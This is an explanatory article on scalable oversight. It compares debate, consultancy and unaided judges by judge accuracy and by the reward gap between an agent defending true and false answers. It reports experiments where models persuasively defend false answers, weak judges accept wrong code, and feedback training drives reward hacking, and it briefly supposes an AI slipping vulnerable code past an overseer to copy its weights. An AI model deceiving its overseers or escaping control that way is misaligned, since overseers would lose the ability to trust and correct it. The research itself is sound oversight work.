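# Measuring honesty incentives by comparing rewards for true and false positions

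## How overseers reward an AI for answers they cannot check

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that an overseer approves of. The reward depends on whether an answer is true if the overseer can check it, but otherwise a false answer that sounds right may be rewarded as much as a true one. Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors could not reliably answer alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines it as the design of training protocols that use the growing abilities of AI systems to help people supervise those same systems accurately.

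The agent is the AI being supervised. It argues for an answer and earns a reward when the judge accepts that answer. The judge is a person or a weaker model that reads the exchange and estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. An oversight protocol is the set of rules for who speaks to the judge, in what order, and how the verdict determines the reward.

Researchers hope to use scalable oversight protocols both to train agents so that honesty is their best policy and to catch finished models in falsehoods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes these two uses. It scores a protocol by comparing an agent's reward for defending a true answer with the same agent's reward for defending a false one.

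### Training on someone's approval

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of several answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

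Another language model can replace the human rater, which is called AI feedback. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI ratings are consistent but have biases that can pass into the trained model. For some mathematics and code, developers need neither kind of rating, because a program can compare the final answer with a reference or run tests.

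When no such program exists and the rater cannot tell true from false, feedback training produces models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In a recent experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers sampled its verdict on each solution eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising after the share of correct answers had peaked and started to fall. The researchers could see this because they had the true answers, which they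 kept out of that training and used only for measurement.

A judge does more harm in training by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is good enough, while the second only withholds a reward.

### One question under four protocols

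A baker sells 20 loaves on Monday, 5 more than on Tuesday. How many does she sell over the two days? She sells 15 on Tuesday, so the answer is 35. A careless reader might think she sells 5 more on Tuesday, which gives 25 for that day and 45 in total. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran four protocols on similar problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and their instructions for writing false answers recommend this kind of confusion between "more" and "less".

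Suppose the judge is a model weak enough to be unsure. The experimenter runs each protocol twice, telling the agent to defend 35 in one run and 45 in the other. The answer the agent is told to defend is its assigned position, and nothing else differs between the two halves of this paired run. The probabilities below are hypothetical.

An unaided judge, called NaiveJudge in the benchmark, reads the question and the two options without hearing any arguments, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to 35 and 0.3 to 45. The agent's reward depends on the probability the judge gave to its assigned answer. These probabilities are the same in both runs because the agent can't influence them, so it does best by giving the answer the judge already thought more likely. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues liken this to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the labels it gets.

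In the next protocol, which the benchmark calls Propaganda, the judge hears a single one-sided argument. In one run, the agent explains that Monday was the better day, so Tuesday must have been 15, and the judge reports 0.8 for 35. In the other, the agent writes that "5 more" gives 25 for Tuesday, and the judge reports 0.6 for 45. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate conversations, and the judge in each has no memory of the other. The protocol is a simplified picture of training on human feedback, where a rater sees an answer together with the case for it and rates it.

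In consultancy, the judge can also question the agent. It might ask why Tuesday should have the higher figure, and the agent must defend 45. Questions can expose a weak argument, but each reply also gives the agent another chance to persuade. In the benchmark, these exchanges lasted two or four turns, and either side could go first. The agent's instructions were to convince the judge whether or not its answer was correct. Suppose the judge assigns 0.9 to 35 at the end of the first run and 0.8 to 45 at the end of the second.

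Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of human-feedback training. Their consultants defended the wrong answer exactly half the time, which makes explicit a dishonesty that ordinary training might produce unprompted. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the protocol twice on every question, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once the wrong one, as in a paired run. Roger proposed a variant, *Open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

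Debate adds an opponent. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In the loaves example, the refutation is short because if Tuesday's figure were 25, Monday's 20 would be 5 fewer than Tuesday's, but in the question it is 5 more. After hearing both sides, the judge reports 0.85 for 35 and 0.15 for 45.

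The agent and its opponent swap answers for the second half of the paired run. If they are copies of the same model and make their statements at the same time, the swap does not change what the judge reads, so a single debate gives both numbers.

### From a probability to a reward

The experiments use two standard formulas to convert the judge's report into a reward. One is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the agent's answer. A report of 0.8 earns ln 0.8, or about −0.22. A report of 1 earns the maximum, 0, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

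The Brier score sums squared errors. If the judge gives 0.8 to the agent's answer and 0.2 to the other, each figure is 0.2 away from full acceptance of the agent's answer (1 and 0), so the squared errors sum to 0.08 and the reward is −0.08. The lowest possible reward is −2, when the judge is certain of the opposite answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues present their theory in log scores because the algebra is simpler, but they calculated their results with Brier scores, which cannot become infinite.

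| Protocol | Who addresses the judge | Probability and log reward when the agent defends 35 (true) | Probability and log reward when the agent defends 45 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | Nobody | 0.70, reward −0.36 | 0.30, reward −1.20 |
| One-sided argument | The agent, once | 0.80, reward −0.22 | 0.60, reward −0.51 |
| Consultancy | The agent, answering questions | 0.90, reward −0.11 | 0.80, reward −0.22 |
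| Debate | The agent and an opponent | 0.85, reward −0.16 | 0.15, reward −1.90 |

Statisticians developed both formulas to grade forecasters. Both are "proper", meaning that a forecaster graded against the truth does best, on average, by reporting her real beliefs. That guarantee covers the judge but not the agent. Michael and colleagues graded the human judges in their experiment on the log of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round the judge requested. They graded each debater on the log of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, whether or not it was correct. A debater arguing for the true answer therefore has an advantage only to the extent that judges are easier to convince of the truth.

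### A correct verdict and a reason to be honest

One can therefore evaluate any protocol by whether the judge reached the right answer and by whether the agent was better off telling the truth. A protocol can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When they let Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answer on a sample of GSM8K problems, it argued for the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would have been right just as often. But the agent would have received the same reward for arguing for 45 as for 35. The correct verdicts come from the model's existing habit of arguing for correct answers, which the protocol gives it no incentive to keep.

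The row for the one-sided argument shows the reverse. The judge favours whichever answer the agent defends, giving 35 a probability of 0.8 when the agent defends 35, and 45 a probability of 0.6 when it defends 45. If a coin toss decides the assigned position, the judge backs the right answer half the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet the agent's reward is −0.22 for defending the truth and −0.51 for defending the falsehood, so honesty earns 0.29 more. This difference is called the reward gap here and the agent score difference in the benchmark.

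### Why the experimenter has to know the answer

Paired runs are possible only on questions whose true answer the experimenter already knows, because nobody can tell an agent to defend the true answer without knowing it. Each question also needs a false answer plausible enough to argue for. For the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote false answers to 100 GSM8K problems. It was told to think of plausible misreadings, draft at least three wrong solutions, rate them, and edit the best one so that its style would not reveal that it was wrong. An earlier project, *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, also used 100 GSM8K problems with invented wrong answers and proofs.

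Researchers were already testing oversight on questions with known answers before this. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues built a research programme on the approach, which they called "sandwiching", a term taken from Cotra. The model under test can offer more knowledge of a subject than non-experts have, but less than experts have. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model, and the researchers use the experts' answers to judge how well they did. In a first trial on two hard question-answering tasks, just talking to the model worked imperfectly but better than the experimenters had expected.

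Someone in these experiments always knows the truth, so the experimenter has to make sure the judge does not. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not, apart from short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Other experiments use a judge model that reasons less well than the agent, and the 2025 benchmark also gave some of its agents a calculator that the judge lacked. These handicaps simulate the case that motivates the research, in which the agent knows more than anyone available to check it. In that case, an experimenter can still run a protocol twice, assigning opposite positions, but cannot tell which reward went to the honest side.

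## The case for measuring judge accuracy

When the experimenter knows the true answer, the simplest way to test an oversight protocol is to count how often the judge arrives at it. Most experiments on debate and consultancy report this figure. The argument for it is that people oversee AI systems to get right answers. Someone who asks a model whether two medicines are safe together needs to know whether to believe the reply, and it doesn't help them to know what reward the model would have received for a different one.

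The argument extends to training. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when the judge marks its answer right and 0 otherwise. If the judge never makes a mistake, the agent is rewarded exactly when it tells the truth, however persuasive it is. Training on mathematics or code with an automatic checker nearly meets this condition. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate before a weaker judge, the model's accuracy levelled off below what a reward based on the true answers can achieve. On this view, what remains is to make the judge's labels as good as the checker's.

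Other researchers have sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) in which debate training produces honest models. It depends on a reward that developers can trust, and on assumptions about whether training converges and whether the agent explores enough. Elasky and colleagues treat accurate labels from the judge as a prerequisite for this argument, because developers can't trust the reward if the labels are bad.

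After training, accuracy matters because accepting a false answer may do harm directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer at this stage is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Under that paper's protocol, acceptance depends only on whether the answer passes a set of checks, each of which has a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

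### Assigning sides at random

In a debate between a true and a false answer, one debater always defends the truth, but in consultancy the experimenter must decide how often the agent will be honest. Experimenters usually toss a coin for each question.

In a reply to Roger's post on open consultancy, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments explained why a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by trusting it blindly, like the judge in OpenTrust. A debate judge can't do this because the two debaters contradict each other. If she works hard and scores 84%, consultancy looks like the better protocol even though its judge did nothing. When sides are random, blind trust scores 50% in consultancy too, and anything above that has to come from what the judge learned during the exchange.

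The researcher wanted to measure how much useful information the judge gains, and an even start leaves the most room for gain. A judge who is evenly split between two answers lacks one bit of information, while a judge who knows that the agent is right 90% of the time lacks only 0.47 bits. In the second case, even a perfect protocol could add less than half as much information, so differences between protocols would be harder to detect. The reply also mentioned that human judges might find it harder to stay calibrated if they started out favoring one answer, meaning that their stated confidence would stop matching how often they were right. Coin-toss consultancy is meant for comparing methods of supervision, and the researcher would not use it to answer real questions.

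Michael and colleagues used this design in 2023, with people as the experts. They recruited 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and collected 413 debates and consultancies on hard reading-comprehension questions. Some sessions used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, instead of human experts. The judges were always human and decided when to stop. A lone consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge could see the same amount of text per round under either protocol.

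Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key. Debates were also shorter, and gave the judge about 0.09 bits of information per round, compared with 0.01 in consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

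With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the false answer and 74% when it defended the true one, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues concluded that as experts become more skilled, consultancy gets worse and debate gets better. The comparison between human and machine experts supports this, but the team did not train any experts to beat the judge, and the experts' main advantage was having read the story. The team also added consultancy partway through data collection, so the conditions were not perfectly matched.

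*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews later experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, which used language models as judges. It reports that these judges were also less accurate in coin-toss consultancy than in debate.

### Labelling answers the agent chose itself

The coin toss forces the consultant to defend answers it would not have given, which may make consultancy look worse than the ordinary practice it represents. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the agent produce its own answer. They tested whether a weaker judge labels that answer correctly, as a developer needs it to when using the label as a reward.

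The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions hidden tests can check, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They compared versions of consultancy and debate. In consultancy, the agent gave a solution and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of the same model acted as a critic and was free to agree or disagree with the solution. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer in both cases, whereas in the 2023 design the judge could not read the story and debaters could help just by quoting from it.

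When the agent chooses its answer and is usually right, a judge can score well by always agreeing, which the coin toss had prevented. In the pairing with the strongest programmer, about 74% of the agent's solutions were correct, so a judge who always agreed would have been about 74% accurate. Consultancy pushes judges towards agreement because they hear only the case in favour. Elasky and colleagues therefore report a measure called macro-F1.

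Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "correct" and one for the label "incorrect". Each F1 score combines precision and recall. For the label "correct", precision is the share of solutions labelled correct that really were correct, and recall is the share of all correct solutions that the judge labelled correct. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. A judge that always agrees has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 1 on correct solutions, for an F1 of 0.85. It never identifies an incorrect solution, so its other F1 is 0 and its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

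The five pairings of agent and judge split into two groups.

| Agent and judge | Task | Solved alone (agent, judge) | Macro-F1 in debate minus consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
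| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The differences in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the safer estimate for that pairing. Their range for the three successful pairings is therefore 7 to 16 points.

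Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the first pairing, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 16.0% of all consultancies and 8.7% of all debates. Since about 26% of the solutions were wrong, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, was about 61% in consultancy and 33% in debate. By the same calculation, it fell from 49% to 22% for the Gemini pairing and from 70% to 47% for the Opus pairing. In the first pairing's consultancies, the judge's overall accuracy of 80% hid its high false-positive rate.

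### Which judges become more accurate

Debate helped in the pairings that met two conditions and not in the others. First, the critic had to be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the answer. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing the two were practically equal, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic.

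The judge also had to check what the critic told it. One programming task asked for a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. For a tree with n nodes, the total can't be lower than 2n − 1, but the agent's program rejected only totals below n. Without the critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge worked out its own three-node example and correctly rejected the program.

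A gpt-oss judge, by contrast, accepted a faulty program with a stated confidence of 0.99, even though the critic had found a real bug that appeared when the input was zero. The judge had written out a table of test results in which it invented a line of code that handled this case. Judges in this pairing had done their own checks to reach 82% of their correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 31% in debate. Another model, Claude Opus, classified the transcripts for this analysis, and no human checked its consistency, so the large drop is more informative than the exact percentages.

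Checking an answer was easier for the agent's model than finding one in every pairing, including the two where debate made no difference, so this simpler explanation can't account for why debate made a difference only in the others. But five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule, and both conditions were unmet in the same two pairings, so their separate effects are unknown.

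Elasky and colleagues also had the larger Qwen model rejudge the debates and consultancies from the first pairing. Macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, it fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. In the successful pairings, judges that heard the critic scored within about 3 points of the critic itself. Accuracy in these debates therefore depended mostly on how good the critic was, and the critics were untrained models with no instruction to mislead.

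In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to assigned positions and compared human judges with AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence both before and after the debate, so each judge's first answer served as a baseline. The researchers recruited people online and kept 507 responses across five conditions, with roughly equal numbers of people who started with correct and incorrect general beliefs about the subject.

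Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. The group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of its gain only brought it up to that level. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less in debate, from 58 to 68. When the researchers combined the verdicts of three people who had seen the same debate and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

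AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers did not tell them what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. When the researchers instructed some judges to start with a correct or an incorrect belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 10 points from debate and GPT-4o about 7, but Sonnet 4's accuracy did not change.

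Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training data, and the ones with an induced false belief may have been affected by conflicting instructions to keep the assigned perspective and to revise it when given good reasons. This explanation fits the finding that a critic has to know more than the judge, but it doesn't explain why Gemma, which had a lot to learn, became worse. In both studies, the benefit of a protocol depended on who was judging, so a developer who plans to use an AI judge in training can't rely on accuracy figures from human judges.

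Carro and colleagues ran consultancy separately for the true and the false statement in each pair, which amounts to a paired run. They pooled the verdicts into one accuracy figure for each group of judges, as the accuracy view recommends, and did not compare what the consultant would have earned on each side.

### What an accuracy figure takes for granted

Accuracy is only as reliable as the answer key. In an earlier experiment, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate made judges much worse on a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench. Judges accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Flaws in the tasks turned out to be the cause. In one task, the description called for a list that included both the start and end dates, but the correct output in the hidden test was one day shorter. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the description,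 the judge accepted them, and the verdict was scored as wrong. An automated review found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Mathematics has a related problem, since an agent can reach the right final number through a faulty argument. A judge who approves that answer is scored as correct, and the reward reinforces the faulty argument along with the number.

The other assumption concerns how often the agent is honest. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy is

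accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × r

where h is the share of sessions in which the agent defends the true answer, a is the share of true answers that the judge accepts, and r is the share of false answers that the judge rejects. The coin toss sets h at one half. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, r was 0.60. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if honest and dishonest sessions were equally common, a must have been about 0.88.

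With those two rates held fixed, if consultants had been honest in six sessions out of seven, consultancy's accuracy would have risen to 84%, the same as debate. If they had been honest more often than that, consultancy would have been more accurate than debate. Even at six out of seven, judges could have been right 86% of the time by trusting every consultant without asking questions. Debate's 10-point advantage therefore depends on consultants lying half the time. Macro-F1 shows when a judge trusts blindly, but Elasky and colleagues still had to use whatever mix of right and wrong answers their agents produced.

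The even split has a reasonable defence. In reply to Roger, the researcher suggested that people overseeing a mostly reliable model would concentrate on the cases where it goes wrong, which moves the mix back towards one half. This works as long as the overseers can tell roughly where those cases are.

During training, though, h does not stay at the value the experimenter set. If false answers earn approval more easily, the agent will give more of them, and it may also get better at defending them, which lowers r. The agents that Elasky and colleagues tested gave wrong answers by mistake, and nobody had rewarded them for getting mistakes past the judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the labels, and note that better labels do not guarantee that a model trained on them will improve.

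## The case for measuring the reward gap

At a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery proposed measuring the agent's incentive directly instead of inferring it from the judge's verdicts. Their measure, the reward gap, doesn't depend on how often the agent is honest at the time of the test.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* gives a practical reason to measure the reward gap. Most published experiments test whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, but AI companies are increasingly likely to train models against such protocols. The paper raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, training will make models more convincing faster than it makes them more accurate. To anticipate this, a developer needs to know how much reward a model would get for a convincing falsehood.

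### The paired run

The benchmark's pseudocode treats each protocol as a function. It takes an agent, a question and an assigned answer, and it returns the probability that the judge gives to that answer. A paired run calls the function twice:

1. Choose a question with a known true answer, and prepare a plausible false one.
2. Fix everything except the assigned position. This includes the agent model, its tools and the wording of its instructions, the judge, the number and order of turns, and the word limit. In debate, the opponent stays the same too, and always defends whichever answer the agent does not.
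3. Tell the agent to defend the true answer. Run the protocol and record p(true), the probability that the judge gives to the true answer.
4. Start again with a judge who has no memory of the first run. Tell the agent to defend the false answer, and record p(false), the probability that the judge gives to the false answer.
5. Convert both probabilities into rewards, and subtract the second from the first.
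6. Repeat this for many questions and average the differences.

With log scores, step 5 becomes

reward gap = log p(true) − log p(false)

In the one-sided argument about the baker's loaves, the judge gave the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when it was true and 0.6 when it was false. The reward gap is the logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, which is 0.29. A gap of zero means that honesty and dishonesty earn the same reward, and a negative gap means that dishonesty earns more.

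Each probability has to come from its own run. After hearing the argument for the true answer, the judge gave 0.8 to that answer and therefore 0.2 to the false one. Putting those two numbers into the formula would give 1.39, almost five times the real gap. The 0.2 is the false answer's probability when nobody defends it, but an agent deciding whether to lie would want to know the probability when it argues for that answer.

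Using the same question for the true and false positions also controls for difficulty. Kenton and colleagues selected consultancies in which the agent defended the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, judges did worse than when the experimenters had assigned the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, comparing a model's own correct answers with its own mistakes would partly mean comparing easy questions with hard ones.

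The procedure still assumes that the agent argues equally well for either side when told to, which models trained to be honest may not do. It also assumes that every answer is either true or false. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the framework could in principle cover tasks with graded answers, if the experimenter can attach a value to each one. The experimenter would then compare the rewards for better and worse behaviour, and honesty would be only one example of better behaviour.

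### What accuracy can hide

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use OpenTrust's judge, which always trusts the agent, as their counterexample to accuracy as a measure of honesty incentives. With this judge, p(true) and p(false) are both 1, so the reward gap is 0 however often the judge is right. An agent that became less honest during further training would lose no reward, and the judge's accuracy would fall with the agent's honesty.

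Real judges can come close to this. Kenton and colleagues studied consultancies in which the consultant defended the answer it preferred. That answer was correct 88% of the time on reading tasks, 84% on text questions with no source to read, and 71% on questions with images. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so their accuracy depended a good deal on how often the consultant was right. The researchers warned that training on such verdicts could amplify the consultant's mistakes.

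The benchmark team also objects to the comparisons experimenters use to interpret accuracy. An accuracy of 75% means little without a baseline, and baselines differ in how much information they give the judge. A debate judge always hears someone defend the truth, while a judge in coin-toss consultancy hears this only half the time. An unaided judge hears no arguments, and when the questions are about a story the judge has not read, almost any relevant quotation helps.

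Kenton and colleagues' results on nine tasks show how much the choice of baseline matters. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, as the debater or consultant, and four models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but the researchers called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

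Debate had mixed results compared with leaving the judge unaided. On reading tasks, it helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did better when they could read the article than they did with debate. On text questions where the judge and the debaters had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

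*Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, an earlier accuracy study by part of the benchmark team, reached a similar result with seven debaters and four judges. Debate slightly outperformed consultancy but did not consistently outperform the unaided judge. A researcher could therefore present debate as a success or a failure by reporting only one of these comparisons.

A paired run needs no second protocol for comparison, because the agent's dishonest run is the baseline for its honest one. The result still depends on how much information the judge has. If the judge could read the article, p(true) would probably rise and p(false) would probably fall under any protocol. The reward gaps of two protocols are therefore comparable only if both protocols use the same questions, agent and judge, and any difference in what the judge can see is part of what the experimenter wants to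 test.

### Debate and the unaided judge

Debate is a special case when both debaters are copies of one model and speak simultaneously, because one debate then supplies both halves of the paired run. If the judge gives p to the true answer, p(true) is p and p(false) is 1 − p. The reward gap becomes

log p − log (1 − p)

The reward gap is the log odds of the true answer. The judge's log score, graded against the truth, is log p. Both rise with p, so on any single question, a change that makes the judge more accurate also makes honesty more rewarding. In the loaves example, the judge gave the true answer a probability of 0.85 after the debate, so the gap is 1.73.

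This equivalence depends on the judge ignoring the order of the arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and more so in debate than in other protocols. Suppose the agent's argument always comes first, and the judge adds 0.05 to the probability of whichever answer comes first. This raises the two probabilities from 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.90 and 0.20. Their difference is still 0.70, but the log gap falls to 1.50. If the agent's argument always came second, the log gap would rise to 2.08. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order was enough, and that they didn't need to run every debate both ways.

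In the same project, the researchers calculated something very close to a reward gap for debate. They had five debaters (four models, one of them in two versions) give opening arguments in 512 debates, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Each debater received one rating for defending the correct answer and another for defending the incorrect one. All five had a higher rating when defending the correct answer, and the researchers called the difference the correct answer advantage.

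On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means the stronger player has ten-to-one odds of winning. A debater's correct answer advantage therefore estimates the log odds that it would beat a copy of itself when it argues for the true answer and the copy argues for the false one, using wins and losses instead of the judge's probability. On reading tasks, the advantage grew slightly with the debater's strength, but it showed no clear trend on text questions without an article. Kenton and colleagues cautioned that such advantages are weak evidence about training, since they had only prompted their models to debate.

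Even in simultaneous debate, the version of a protocol with the better average judge score over several questions can have the smaller average reward gap. In a hypothetical test of two versions on two questions, the first version's judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 both times, while the second's gives it 0.99 on one question and 0.3 on the other. The first version has the better average log score (−0.36 against −0.61) but the smaller average reward gap (0.85 against 1.87), because the second judge's near-certainty on one question outweighs its mistake on the other.

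The erratic judge's average gap is favourable, but on the question it got wrong the gap is −0.85, so an agent would earn more by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work look at the worst gaps as well as the average, because a very capable AI might need only one opportunity, such as a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer and lets the AI copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

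The same formula applies to the unaided judge, because the agent cannot influence that judge's verdict. If the judge gives 0.7 to the true answer and 0.3 to the false one, the gap is 0.85. This gap measures how far the judge's existing beliefs lean towards the truth. It is positive on questions the judge would probably get right alone and negative on the others.

The unaided judge's gap of 0.85 gives experimenters a useful threshold. The one-sided argument about the loaves had a gap of 0.29, and consultancy, at 0.9 and 0.8, had a gap of only 0.12. Both are below the threshold, even though the judge heard more than it did unaided. The agent's arguments helped the false answer more than the true one, so a developer would give the agent a stronger incentive to be honest by not letting it argue. Consultancy also fell well below the unaided judge in the benchmark's own results.

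### How the gap relates to accuracy

The always-trusting judge shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they do in practice. The algebra here is worked out from the definitions, not taken from a published source.

The simplest reward gives the agent 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 if not. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the Qwen and gpt-oss experiments described earlier, treats the judge's labels as rewards of this kind. As before, a is the share of true answers that the judge accepts, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of false answers it accepts. On average, the agent earns a by defending true answers and f by defending false ones, so the reward gap is a − f.

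The accuracy formula given earlier also contained h, the share of sessions in which the agent defends the true answer, and r, the share of false answers that the judge rejects, which is 1 − f. When a coin toss assigns the positions, h is one half, and the formula simplifies to

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (a − f)

Accuracy is then one half plus half the reward gap. The human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues had an accuracy of 74%, or a reward gap of 0.48, and their human debates had an accuracy of 84%, or a gap of 0.68. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted 74% of its true answers and 13% of its false ones, for a gap of 0.61. GPT-4, which defended false answers poorly, had a stronger incentive to be honest than the human consultants did.

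Experiments that assigned sides by coin toss were therefore already measuring a reward gap, at least for a reward of 0 or 1. Kenton and colleagues averaged the judge's accuracy over both sides of every consultancy. The gap can be calculated from that average, so when they found that debate beat consultancy, they also showed that debate had the larger gap. The benchmark paper's objection to accuracy doesn't apply to their comparison of these two protocols.

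For any other mix of honest and dishonest sessions, the formula has an extra term:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (a − f) + (h − ½) × (a + f − 1)

The sum a + f is greater than 1 if the judge tends to agree with the agent and less than 1 if the judge tends to disagree. The last term therefore raises accuracy when an agreeable judge meets a mostly honest agent. For the always-trusting judge, a and f are both 1, so the gap contributes nothing. If h is 0.9, the last term contributes 0.4 and accuracy is 0.9. In simultaneous debate between copies, a + f is exactly 1 if the order of the arguments makes no difference. The last term is then zero, so accuracy doesn't depend on how often the agent is honest.

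The consultancies between the two larger Qwen models show how large the extra term can be in a real experiment. The judge was 80% accurate. It accepted about 61% of the incorrect programs and, by the same calculation, about 95% of the correct ones. The difference is 0.34, which on its own would give an accuracy of 67%. The other 13 points arose because the judge tended to agree and the agent was usually right. These figures are only a rough guide to the incentive, because they do not come from paired runs and the tasks the agent failed were probably harder.

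### Choosing the score

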